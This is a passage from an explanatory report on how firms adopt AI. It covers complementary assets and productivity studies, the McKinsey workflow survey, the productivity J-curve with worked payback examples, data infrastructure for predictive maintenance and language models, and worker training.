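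A cheaper alternative is to give AI to every firm and randomise only the complement. One recent experiment with startups did something similar, randomising advice on using AI in production. This design measures how much the complement adds in firms that have AI, which is often what a manager wants to know, but it does not measure complementarity, because the advice might have helped just as much without AI.

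### Why AI users are more productive

*A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) is a good test of this reasoning. Calvino and Fontanelli had experts in 11 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and Korea, run the same code on official firm surveys, so that confidential data did not have to cross borders. The results concern AI before the generative AI boom.

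The first comparison relates labour productivity, measured by sales per employee, to AI use and basic firm characteristics. AI users were more productive on average, especially among large firms. The second comparison also accounts for ICT skills and training, other digital technologies and digital infrastructure. AI users' advantage then shrank considerably or disappeared, while these other assets remained linked to higher productivity.

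A standard formula explains how this happens:

Without a control for the asset, AI users' measured productivity advantage equals their advantage with the control plus an additional amount. That amount is the productivity difference that goes with the asset, multiplied by how much more common the asset is among AI users.

If firms with a modern customer database are 20 percent more productive, and AI users are 50 percentage points more likely to have one, the database alone accounts for 10 percentage points of AI users' productivity advantage. A firm would not get this part of the gain by buying AI.

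The newer study by Calvino and colleagues confirms the pattern. Before they controlled for skills and digital assets, the productivity advantage of AI users ranged from 7.7 percent in France to 31 percent in Belgium. With those controls, the advantage remained statistically significant in only two of ten countries. The other eight may still have a moderate advantage that was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. Firms that used 3D printing were not generally more productive even before the controls, so using an advanced technology is not always a sign of a better firm.

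These results do not prove complementarity, although the co-adoption evidence supports it, since AI users tend to have more skills and digital technology. The productivity comparison adds the digital assets to the equation as separate terms and does not multiply them by AI use. It therefore shows that the assets account for much of the productivity difference between AI users and other firms, but not that AI raises productivity more in firms that have them. AI users' advantage would also disappear once the assets were included if AI had no effect and digitally advanced firms were just more likely to try it.

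In a companion study, *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, Calvino and Fontanelli (2023) matched a survey of about 9,000 French firms' technology use in 2018 with company accounts, which also let them control for past productivity. The link between AI use and productivity disappeared for AI users as a whole. They concluded that it came largely from productive, highly digital firms choosing to use AI. The link remained for firms that developed their own AI, even in a model that tries to correct for hidden differences between adopters and other firms. These firms may have gained because they already had the specialists they needed. But firms able to build their own AI in 2018 were unusual, and statistical corrections may miss some of what set them apart.

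### When controls remove a real effect

A serious objection to controlling for training and data is that it can remove part of AI's effect. If buying AI leads a firm to train its staff or build a database, the resulting gains are partly due to AI.

Leaving aside differences in quality, AI adds 2 and training adds 3 in the invented firms described earlier. If 20 percent of firms would train their staff without AI and 60 percent would do so after buying it, the average gain from buying AI is 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2. A study that controls for training would find a gain of only 2. A government can use the larger figure to predict what happens if more firms buy AI, as long as it also counts the cost of the extra training. The smaller figure is the useful one for a manager who wants to know what the tool adds if nothing else changes.

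Strong complementarity makes the controlled figure harder to interpret. Suppose output is 100 without AI or digital assets, 100 with AI alone, 110 with the assets alone and 120 with both. AI adds nothing without the assets and 10 with them. With equal numbers of firms in each group, a regression without an interaction term would estimate AI's effect at 5, which is wrong for every firm.

How much the objection matters depends on which investment came first. Fast broadband and software for managing customers and orders mostly spread before AI, and Calvino and colleagues found that advanced technologies tend to build on them, so controlling for these assets is reasonable. Controlling for training is more doubtful, because a firm may begin it only after buying an AI tool. Even past productivity can be a bad control if the firm was already using AI then. The best solution is to measure the complements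 before adoption, which a survey that covers everything at once cannot do. The objection therefore weakens Calvino and Fontanelli's evidence that AI added little to productivity, but the original gap between AI users and other firms still does not measure AI's effect.

### Workflow redesign and profit in the McKinsey survey

Managers are more likely to have heard the claim that companies profit from AI when they redesign their work around it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the latest in a series of surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, supports this claim. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations in May and June 2026, so unlike the official surveys, this one covers generative AI and AI agents.

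Thirty-seven percent of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. McKinsey defines "high performers" as respondents who attribute at least 5 percent of these earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. Ninety-two respondents, about 6 percent of the total, met this definition. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the 1,429 other AI users.

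The gap is large, but it shows how common redesign was among high performers. A manager deciding whether to redesign work needs to know how common high performers were among organisations that had redesigned. If 73 percent of the 92 high performers and 25 percent of the others had redesigned workflows, that makes about 67 and 357 respondents. So roughly 16 percent of respondents whose organisations had redesigned workflows were high performers, compared with about 2 percent of the rest. Redesign is associated with a much better chance of success, but most respondents whose organisations had redesigned work were not high performers. These figures are approximate because McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world output.

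The survey cannot test for complementarity. Its questions covered redesign only in organisations that use AI, and only redesign made because of AI. Two of the four groups are therefore missing, and the answers cannot show whether the same redesign would have helped without AI.

The survey also cannot show that redesign caused the profits. High performers differed in many other ways. They were twice as likely to report committed senior leaders and to have a set process for measuring what AI achieves, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI. Any of these could matter more than redesign, and early profits from AI could have paid for all of them. Respondents also estimated AI's contribution to profits themselves, and someone who has just led an expensive redesign has a reason to overestimate it. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey argues that the high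 performers' advantage "cannot be reduced to budget" and that their practices reinforce one another. She may be right, but she bases the second point on McKinsey's experience with clients, and the survey does not test it.

In 2025, 55 percent of McKinsey's high performers reported redesigned workflows. A year later nearly three-quarters did, yet high performers remained about 6 percent of respondents. This counts slightly against the idea that redesign turns ordinary AI users into high performers, although the benefits may take longer than a year. McKinsey could use the 552 respondents who answered in both years to check whether those who had redesigned workflows by 2025 were more likely to become high performers by 2026. With perhaps 30 or 40 high performers in that group, the answer would be imprecise, but it would at least show which came first.

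### Questions to ask of an adoption study

- What kind of AI does the study cover, and in which years?
- Does it include firms with neither investment, with each one alone and with both, and how many firms are in the smallest group?
- Did the researchers measure performance, or did they ask managers how much AI had helped?
- Did they estimate an interaction, or did they only control for the complement?
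- Why did some firms adopt AI and others not, and why did some make the complementary investment?
- Was the complement in place before the firm adopted AI?
- If the study uses an instrument, which firms' decisions did it change?
- How long after adoption did the researchers measure the results?

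## Why costs come before gains

Firms usually pay for the changes that AI requires before they benefit from them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) showed that standard productivity statistics exaggerate this delay. Its model applies to any general-purpose technology that benefits firms only after they invest heavily in intangible capital.

### How unrecorded investment distorts productivity

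An insurer that pays its staff to reorganise the claims department may gain as much as if it had paid them to build an office. Statisticians would count the office as output, but the accounts show only the wages for the reorganisation. Chad Syverson makes a similar comparison in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Productivity looks too low because statisticians count the hours worked but not the asset those hours produced.

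A hypothetical firm produces 100 units a year with a fixed staff and fixed equipment. For one year, it diverts effort that would have produced 8 units to cleaning its data and redesigning its work around an AI tool. From the next year, the clean data and new routines raise output to 106.

| | Before | While building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 92 | 106 |
| Unrecorded asset built | 0 | 8 | 0 |
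| True output | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 92 | 106 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | about 103 |

The final 106 is real, and so is the rise in output per worker. But measured TFP is now too high, because the calculation leaves out the new asset as an input. If a similar asset would cost 3 a year to rent, about half of the extra 6 units is the return on that asset, and true TFP has risen by only about 3 percent. Measured TFP therefore dips and then climbs above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J.

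An earlier draft by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) gives the error in measured TFP growth. For a single technology it is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (i − k).

- Y is measured output.
- I is the amount of the technology that firms buy in a year and z is its price, so zI/Y is spending on the technology as a share of output.
- λ is what one unit of the technology is worth once it is installed and working. If a $1,000 computer is worth $3,000 together with the training and routines built around it, λ/z is 3, and each dollar of spending comes with 2 dollars of unrecorded value.
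- i is the growth rate of investment in the technology, and k is the growth rate of the stock that firms already own.

Suppose software spending is 2 percent of output and λ/z is 10. If software investment grows by 9 percent a year and the software stock by 6 percent, true growth exceeds measured growth by (10 − 1) × 0.02 × (0.09 − 0.06), or 0.54 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 4 percent while the stock still grows by 6 percent, measured growth exceeds true growth by 0.36 points. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate. Spending on research and development hardly distorted measured productivity in the draft's calculations because, although large, it has grown steadily for decades.

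Another assumption of the model is that, on average, the unrecorded assets are worth what they cost. A firm that spends 8 units cleaning data nobody uses will have the same fall to 92 but no rise to 106, so a dip is not evidence that a gain is coming.

### Building an asset or losing output

Some of the fall in output may be a loss the firm never recovers. While employees learn a new system, they work slowly, make mistakes and send orders out late. Economists call this lost output an adjustment cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that each further increase in the pace of investment reduces output by more than the last.

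If 5 of the 8 units went into data and routines and 3 were lost to disruption, the firm's true output was 97. Managers should record the 5 units as an investment and judge them by their return, because cutting them to raise this year's productivity would leave the AI tool without the data it needs. They should reduce the disruption behind the other 3, for example by training people before the switch or changing one department at a time.

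A slower changeover also delays the benefits. Suppose disruption would cost a firm 8 units if it made the change in one year, but only 2 units a year, or 4 in total, if it spread the change over two years. The slower plan saves 4 units but delays the benefits by a year. The firm should therefore choose the faster plan if the benefits are worth 6 units a year, and the slower one if they are worth 3.

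Managers can estimate the split from project records. Hours spent labelling claims or writing new procedures produce something lasting, while hours spent redoing botched orders do not. Outsiders can't estimate it as easily, because measured output is 92 in both cases. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports that American manufacturers tended to lose productivity after adopting industrial AI and recover later. It also reports that older firms let some management routines lapse, which suggests that part of their loss was disruption.

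### When the firm recovers its costs

The payback date doesn't depend on which of the two causes lies behind the dip. If output is D units below its old level for n years and then G units above it, the firm has recovered its losses after

n + (D × n)/G years.

The firm in the example loses 8 units in the first year and then gains 6 a year. Its output passes the old level after one year, but it makes up the loss only after 1 + 8/6 years, or two years and four months. The table shows how this time depends on the size and length of the dip, with the later gain fixed at 6 units a year.

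| Output lost per year | Dip lasts 1 year | Dip lasts 2 years | Dip lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 8 | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 16 | 3.7 years | 7.3 years | 11.0 years |

A long dip delays payback more than a deep one. Losing 8 units a year for two years adds up to the same loss as losing 16 in one year, but the firm with the shorter dip recovers its losses a year earlier because its gains start sooner. A smaller dip also speeds payback. If better preparation cuts the loss in the original example from 8 units to 6, the firm breaks even after two years.

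These figures ignore interest and assume that the gain lasts, but customer records go stale and rivals catch up. If the gain starts at 6 units a year and shrinks by 1 unit every year, it totals only 21 units. A firm that loses 8 units a year for two years then recovers its losses 5.3 years after the dip begins. If the dip lasts three years, the firm loses 24 units and never recovers them all.

### How much firms invest beyond the technology

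Firms rarely record what they spend on routines and know-how, so economists infer it from the stock market. They regress companies' market values on their recorded assets. If investors pay far more than a dollar for each dollar of computers a company owns, the excess may be the value of the training and reorganisation that came with the computers.

In a 2002 study, Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value. Subtracting the dollar itself leaves almost $11 of unrecorded value. The standard error was about $4, so the true market value could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this result in their draft, where they also estimate that each dollar invested in research and development has a market value of roughly two to three dollars, based on American listed companies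 from 1961 to 2017.

The draft has no comparable company data on software, so it uses a range of values guided by the 2002 study. In the published article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that, after adjusting for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

None of these numbers is an estimate for AI. The draft calculates how large the figure for AI would have to be to explain why American economic growth was slower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. The shortfall in output was $107 billion a year, and companies had invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. Each dollar of that recorded investment would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered that plausible, but the calculation starts from the shortfall it is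 meant to explain.

Market values are also a crude guide to intangible investment. Well-run companies may buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons. In a boom, the method counts investors' enthusiasm for AI as intangible capital. It also can't separate the value of intangible assets from the cost of disruption, because a company that has already paid its adjustment costs is worth more than a rival that still has to. The 2002 figure is good evidence that computers needed a lot of other spending, but it doesn't show that a manager needs to budget $11 for every dollar of chatbot subscriptions.

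Unrecorded investment does not explain every disappointing productivity figure. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, and in the draft, counting the missing assets made that slowdown larger because it raised growth before 2004 by more than it raised growth afterwards.

### Electric motors and factory buildings

The standard historical example is factory electrification, largely because of Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Managers had to place machines near the shafts and stack them on several floors to keep the shafts short. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, belts and building, so the factories worked much as before.

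Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building new factories, and owners had little reason to tear down old ones that were still in good condition.

Electricity took roughly forty years to raise overall productivity, and for much of that time most factories had no electric motors. By David's figures, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half. The delay therefore reflects both slow adoption and slow adjustment, and only the adjustment follows the J-curve, in which costs come before gains. A firm that built a well-designed electric factory in 1910 did not have to wait forty years to benefit.

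The gains from computers took less time to appear. Computers spread through offices from the late 1970s, and American productivity growth rose from 1.4 to 2.7 percent a year between 1995 and 2005. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), citing the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, notes that growth was lower after the arrival of both electricity and information technology than in the decades just before. A J-curve would produce this pattern, although the early computer age also coincided with the oil shocks of the 1970s.

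The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that time and investment are enough to bring the gains. As Hazan summarises his argument, the computer boom lasted barely a decade and hardly spread beyond the United States, because regulation, academic incentives and a shortage of new businesses held it back. If Frey is right, a country could go through the initial fall in productivity and see little of the later increase.

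### Is the upturn visible in 2026?

Syverson calculates that American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a similar rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The yearly and quarterly figures imply an annual rate of about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters, so a single quarter is weak evidence of an upturn.

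Brynjolfsson thinks the upturn has begun. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson concluded that the United States was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm this. The 2.1 percent growth recorded since then is above the earlier average but below his estimate for 2025.

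Syverson, his co-author on the J-curve, says it is too early to tell where on the curve the economy is. The Economic Innovation Group essay points out that productivity growth sped up when AI investment was still small, and just after a rise in business formation and job switching. Productivity growth has picked up more in sectors that use more AI, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is more than twice as strong when retail, which uses little AI and improved a lot, is left out, though Syverson admits that excluding an inconvenient sector is risky.

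Economists at the Federal Reserve are mostly cautious as well. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the pickup. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall change. In *The AI Moment?* (February 2026), Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, called AI's effect uncertain. Researchers at her bank, quoted by Fortune (2026), think a boom may already be under way but "will only become clear in retrospect", as in the mid-1990s.

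Hazan cites work by Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio that attributes about half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI. But that estimate covers software of every kind, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. Calculations of this type also normally assume that capital earns enough to cover its cost, so they cannot show whether the spending on AI paid off.

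It is also hard to treat the pickup as proof of a J-curve, because investment in AI is still growing fast and, according to the formula, fast-growing investment holds measured productivity down. For AI to be raising measured productivity already, the gains from earlier investment must exceed the output that firms are now diverting to new projects. That is possible, but nobody has measured either amount. Current evidence better supports the cautious reading, since the pickup started too early for AI to have caused all of it.

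### Why a J-curve claim needs a deadline

Syverson writes that even a long period of slow growth would not show that AI has no effect, because earlier technologies may have depressed measured productivity for well over a decade. He is right, so anyone who predicts a J-curve should also give a date by which gains must appear for the prediction to hold.

A firm can set a deadline for the gains before it starts. The managers in the example could write down that output will fall by no more than 8 percent, pass its old level in the second year and make up the losses four months into the third. If output is still at 95 at the end of the second year, and similar firms have not suffered the same fall, the plan has failed. The managers may still have good reasons to continue, but they should have to argue for the money again. A deadline can also be too strict, so it should reflect how long the change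 takes, which may be three months for a new approval rule or three years for rebuilding a database.

The managers should also name the asset they expect to build, such as a set of cleaned customer records, and check that it exists. A firm that buys chatbot licences and changes nothing else has built no intangible asset, so it has no reason to expect the later rise in productivity that the J-curve describes. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that if investment in a new technology generates no significant intangible capital, it is not a general-purpose technology at that point.

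For the economy as a whole, a deadline is useful only if the predicted gain is large enough to detect. Among the forecasts Hazan collects, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise TFP by about 0.53 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.05 percentage points a year, which is far too little to see in national statistics. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors expect 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, which would be hard to miss. Believers in the larger forecast could agree now that it will have failed if productivity growth is back at 1.5 percent in 2030 despite widespread use of AI. Comparing industries would be a better test, because a recession or an oil shock affects many of them at once. If the industries that invested most in both AI and the accompanying changes by 2026 have not pulled ahead of similar industries by 2030, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for today's small gains.

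## Building the data infrastructure

An AI tool can only use information that a firm has recorded, can find and has the right to use. Data infrastructure is everything that makes this possible: digital records, common names and definitions, connected computer systems, storage and computing power, access rights, quality checks and upkeep. Most firms built some of it before they considered AI, usually to run their accounts or sell online.

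### What a maintenance tool needs

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings to forecast which machines will break down, so that mechanics can repair them beforehand. For example, the managers of a bottling plant with 50 pumps might want a week's warning before a pump fails. The model would have to learn from readings taken a week before pumps failed and readings from pumps that kept running. If the plant has three years of vibration readings and a maintenance log listing 120 bearing replacements, it seems well prepared.

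But the log does not give the reason for each replacement. In 30 cases the pump had broken down, and in the other 90 the mechanics were following a service schedule. The records have no labels, the engineers' term for the correct answer attached to each example. If a model treated all 120 replacements as failures, three-quarters of its examples of failing pumps would be healthy ones, and it would mostly learn to predict the service schedule.

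The plant may be able to recover the labels from other records. A broken pump stops the production line, and shift supervisors write down every stoppage. If they write in paper notebooks, someone has to type up three years of notes before a computer can use them.

The plant then has to match stoppages to pumps. The same pump may be listed as P-14 in the maintenance log, by a serial number in the sensor system and as "the syrup pump" in the supervisors' notes. Without a common identifier, nobody can reliably combine the three records. The shifts also need a common definition of a breakdown. If the day shift records every stop as a breakdown and the night shift records only those that need a mechanic, pumps will seem to fail more often by day.

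To train a model, an engineer can export the records and merge them by hand once. Daily warnings require new readings every day, so the firm has to connect its systems. Otherwise, the engineer has to merge the data by hand each day, and the warnings stop when the engineer is away.

Storage can be a problem too. A sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second, at two bytes each, produces about 1.7 gigabytes a day, and 50 of them produce more than 30 terabytes a year. A plant without enough space might keep only hourly averages, which erase the rapid vibrations that reveal a worn bearing. It could instead rent storage and computing power over the internet (cloud computing), but it would need a connection that can upload 8 megabits a second continuously.

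The plant may also lack the right to use its own data. If the pump manufacturer runs the sensors under a service contract, the plant needs permission to export the readings. Notes that name individual mechanics are personal data, so the plant needs rules about who can read them. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Danish firms in which legal issues were the most common concern about adopting AI, at 45 percent, followed by insufficient infrastructure at 40 percent and acquisition costs at 29 percent.

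Some data errors go unnoticed unless someone checks for them. Suppose the mechanics enter all their repairs on Friday. A pump that failed on Monday and was running again on Tuesday then appears to have failed on Friday, and the readings from just before Friday come from a pump with a new bearing. Comparing each recorded repair date with the day the pump stopped would reveal the mistake.

Even perfect records would contain only 30 failures. If the plant sets aside 10 of them to test the model and the model predicts 8, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Other plants with the same pumps could contribute more examples, but only if they record failures in the same way, and Zeng and colleagues note that a single firm has little control over whether they do.

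Once the tool is running, the data need upkeep. A replacement sensor may give higher readings than the old one, or a new drink may make the pumps work harder, and the model will then raise false alarms or miss failures. Acting on the tool's warnings also makes new data harder to label, because once mechanics replace a bearing, nobody knows whether the pump would have failed. Unless they record the condition of every bearing they remove, the plant will gradually run out of new labels.

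### What a language model needs

A general language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so the plant can use one without any labelled failures. It can read "bearing shot, swapped it" in a mechanic's note and infer that the pump had broken down. An agent is a language model that carries out several steps by itself using other software, for example by ordering a new bearing and booking the repair. The three kinds of tool have different needs:

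| | Model trained on the plant's data | Language model that reads documents | Agent that also acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples | Many, with correct labels | Few or none | Few or none |
| Format | Consistent numbers and codes | Ordinary text is fine | Ordinary text, plus systems it can operate |
| Identifiers | Must match across all the training data | Help it find the right record | Essential for every action |
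| Access rights | Set for each data set | Must match those of the person asking | Must also limit what it can change |
| Typical failure | Bad forecasts after conditions change | An answer from an outdated manual | A repair order for the wrong pump |

Access rights need more attention with language models than with a trained model. Many firms have shared folders that are open to all staff by mistake. Employees rarely come across a salary file there, but a language model that searches every folder can include its contents in the answer to an innocent question.

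Danish adoption rates fit the idea that generative AI needs less preparation than older types of AI. Pulito and colleagues used two official surveys, with 2,326 responses in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024. About 31 percent of firms used at least one of four older types: machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. In 2024, about half used generative AI, though that may include firms where a few employees simply use ChatGPT.

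Generative AI still seems to benefit from digital records. The Danish researchers scored firms from 0 to 18 on how far they stored information digitally in six areas, including finance, customer feedback and production. Firms that scored about 5 points higher were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use older types of AI, and the pattern for generative AI was similar. However, firms reported both in the same survey, so some may have digitised their records because they had adopted AI.

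### Business software and the cloud

Calvino and Fontanelli found similar evidence in French data from before the generative AI boom. They counted how many of three business technologies each firm used in 2018: enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps orders, stock and accounts in one system; customer relationship management (CRM) software; and e-commerce. Each additional technology was associated with a 2.4 percentage point higher probability of using AI, compared with an average probability of 11.4 percent. A broadband connection of at least 100 megabits a second was associated with a further 2.8 points.

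The link was proportionally stronger for firms that developed their own AI. Each additional technology was associated with a rise of 1.2 percentage points for developers, relative to an average of 3.2 percent, and 1.9 points for firms that bought AI from others, relative to an average of 9.9 percent. This makes sense if business software helps mainly by storing data in a usable form, since developers are more likely to train models on their own records. But these are associations, and the study did not test whether the technologies work better together than separately.

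Digital assets may also explain why large firms use AI more. French firms with at least 250 employees were 7 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms with fewer than 20. After Calvino and Fontanelli accounted for digital skills, broadband and business software, the difference fell to about 1 percentage point and was no longer statistically significant.

*Embracing the digital transition* (Bencivelli, Formai and colleagues, 2025) uses Bank of Italy surveys of firms with at least 20 employees. Between 2020 and 2024, the share using cloud computing rose from 28 to 52 percent and the share using AI from 4 to 13 percent, though only 13 percent of the firms using AI in 2024 used it extensively. Firms that used the cloud in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2024 and to be early users of generative AI, after accounting for size, region, age, exports and membership of a business group.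 This too is an association, although AI use in 2024 cannot have caused cloud use in 2020.

Bencivelli and colleagues treat the cloud as a requirement for AI, which is probably too strong. In Denmark, 12 percent of firms using the older types of AI did not consider cloud services important to their IT. Danish firms that relied on the cloud were more likely to adopt AI, but among adopters they did not use a wider range of advanced technologies. Firms with more digital records were more likely to adopt AI and, among adopters, used a wider range of these technologies. Cloud services may therefore help firms start using AI, while digital records matter more for the range of technologies they use.

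Firms may build the data infrastructure that AI needs for other reasons, such as supporting remote work. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that hired more remote workers in 2021 and 2022 later used more generative AI. In calls with investors, companies linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud access and security, and later linked generative AI to the same kinds of investment. The evidence is descriptive, but it fits the idea that earlier spending makes the next technology cheaper to adopt.

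### Gas pipelines and fast internet in Turkey

A stronger test uses infrastructure that reached firms for reasons unrelated to their interest in AI. *AI unbound* (Bilgin and Ottaviano, 2026) does this with the expansion of Turkey's natural gas network, combining administrative records with a nationally representative survey of firms from 2021 to 2024. AI use was concentrated among large firms and in regions with fast broadband and nearby data centres, particularly for cloud-based and software-intensive applications.

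In Turkey, gas pipelines affect internet access because the state gas company, BOTAŞ, laid optical fibre beside them to detect leaks and monitor pressure. A 2011 reform allowed private internet providers to use this fibre. Digging trenches for new cable is expensive, so this let providers extend fast internet more cheaply to places near a pipeline.

*Breaking Invisible Barriers* (Demir, Javorcik and Panigrahi, 2026) confirms the link for 2012 to 2019. A province's distance from the pipelines was not clearly related to its income per person or internet use before the reform, but closer provinces got fibre sooner. A 10 percent increase in a province's fibre made firms there almost 4 percentage points more likely to have a connection above 100 megabits a second.

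Bilgin and Ottaviano use differences in when the network reached each place. They argue that energy needs determined the routes, so the pipelines' arrival was unrelated to local demand for digital technology. Using difference-in-differences, they find that better connections increased AI adoption, especially of software-intensive technologies and among small and medium-sized firms. They then use the infrastructure as an instrument for AI adoption and find that firms that adopted AI because of better connections became more productive, exported a larger share of their sales and shifted their workforce towards IT-related jobs.

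The finding about adoption is more convincing than the one about productivity, because fast internet also helps firms in ways unrelated to AI. Demir and colleagues found that when fibre connections between two provinces improved by 10 percent, firms raised the share of supplies they bought from the other province by 4.3 percent. They estimate that fibre raised real income in the median province by 0.36 percent a year between 2012 and 2019, a period mostly before AI was common. Demir and Grover found that fibre also raised formal employment and wages (*Do Investments in Digital Infrastructure Improve Employment Outcomes?*). *The Impact of Broadband Adoption on Firm Productivity* (2026), which uses Turkish data up to 2015, links fixed broadband other than DSL (the older service over telephone lines) to higher total factor productivity.

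Even a small effect of this kind could greatly distort the estimate. Suppose new fibre leads an extra 5 percent of firms to adopt AI and, by giving firms better suppliers, raises average productivity by 1 percent. Using fibre as the instrument would attribute the whole gain to AI use by the new adopters. Their estimated productivity gain from AI would be 1 percent ÷ 0.05, or 20 percent, even if AI had no effect.

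The pipelines also deliver gas, and cheaper energy could directly raise a factory's output and exports. Officials may also send new pipelines to regions where they expect industry to grow. The older pipelines are less open to this objection because engineers planned them decades earlier. But Demir and colleagues found that distant provinces had almost caught up in fibre by 2018, so the old routes can explain little about AI use after 2021. The earthquakes of February 2023 could also distort the comparison if the worst-hit provinces were connected unusually early or late.

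Better internet connections led more Turkish firms to adopt AI, as one would expect if the two are complements. But *AI unbound* does not compare the gain from AI in firms with and without fast internet, and fibre is only part of the infrastructure that the bottling plant needs. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, comes closer to showing whether infrastructure raises the gain from AI, because it estimates how that gain varies with European firms' spending on software and data.

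### Must a firm fix all its data first?

Most firms that use AI started before all their data was in order, though managers are often told to do that first. Danish firms using older types of AI averaged 13.7 out of 18 for digital records, compared with 10.8 for other firms. French firms that bought AI in 2018 had, on average, just over one of the three business technologies.

Many firms start with the tools that need the least preparation. In a second paper on Turkey, *Skills, not scale* (2026), Bilgin and Ottaviano find that firms tend to adopt generative AI first and add traditional AI later. Traditional AI was more common in firms that were larger and had more skilled workers. Generative AI use also depended on skills, but it was no more common in larger firms. In Denmark, however, larger firms used generative AI more, perhaps because they are more likely to have at least one employee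 using ChatGPT.

Firms that adopt AI with incomplete data do not necessarily gain from it. French firms that bought AI were not clearly more productive than similar firms, and low digitisation may be one reason why some American factories lost so much after adopting it. These results support preparing the data that a particular tool needs, but do not show that a firm must also prepare everything else.

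Preparing all the data first is also risky. Suppose a firm has 20 possible AI projects, each needing data work that costs 8 units, and that a shared list of identifiers for all its machines and customers costs another 20 units in total. The firm would spend 180 units before its first gain. If it then went ahead with only five projects, the 120 units spent on data for the other 15 would be wasted. Building the list and preparing the data for one project first would cost 28 units.

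If every project prepares its own data without the shared list, each might spend 6 units matching names, which brings its cost to 14. Three projects would then cost 42, slightly less than the 44 they would cost with the list, but four would cost 56, compared with 52 with the list. A firm that expects to carry out at least four projects should therefore build the list early and prepare the rest of the data only when a project needs them.

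Firms can also lower the cost of preparing data for one kind of AI by using another. A language model could sort the bottling plant's 120 log entries into breakdowns and routine replacements wherever the mechanics' notes give a clue, and a mechanic could check the results.

A firm should fix its access rights before it lets a language model or agent search its files, because a leaked salary list cannot be taken back. It should also start recording now any information that it could not reconstruct later. The bottling plant, for example, can add a box to its repair form for the reason for each repair, at almost no cost. If it waits three years, it will have three more years of bearing replacements that nobody can explain.

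## Training workers and hiring specialists

The bottling plant in the previous section could have perfect pump records and still gain nothing from them. Someone has to connect the records to a model, and a mechanic has to judge whether a warning is worth stopping the line for. If the warnings save the mechanics time, the plant also needs other useful work for them to do.

Surveys usually put all three needs under one heading. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that about 70 percent of some 6,000 firms used AI in 2025, but only 7 percent described their use as significant. Among non-users and light users, the most common obstacle was a lack of AI skills. A firm could give that answer because it cannot find a data engineer or because its office staff don't know what to ask a chatbot.

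### Specialists, users and people who change jobs

Specialists build AI tools or connect bought ones to a firm's systems. They train for months or years to learn how to merge records, test a model on cases it has not seen and limit what an AI agent can change. A firm may need only one or two specialists, but some tools produce nothing without them, as in the economic model by Gries and Naudé described earlier. A firm that buys a finished product relies on the seller's specialists, though it may still need someone to connect the product to its own records.

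Users need far less training. A course of an hour or a day can teach them which tasks suit the tool, what background information to give it and how to check the result. This training could raise output by getting more employees to use the tool, helping each get more out of it, or reducing the number of mistakes that reach customers. A good course also teaches people when not to use the tool, which might have helped the Boston consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities.

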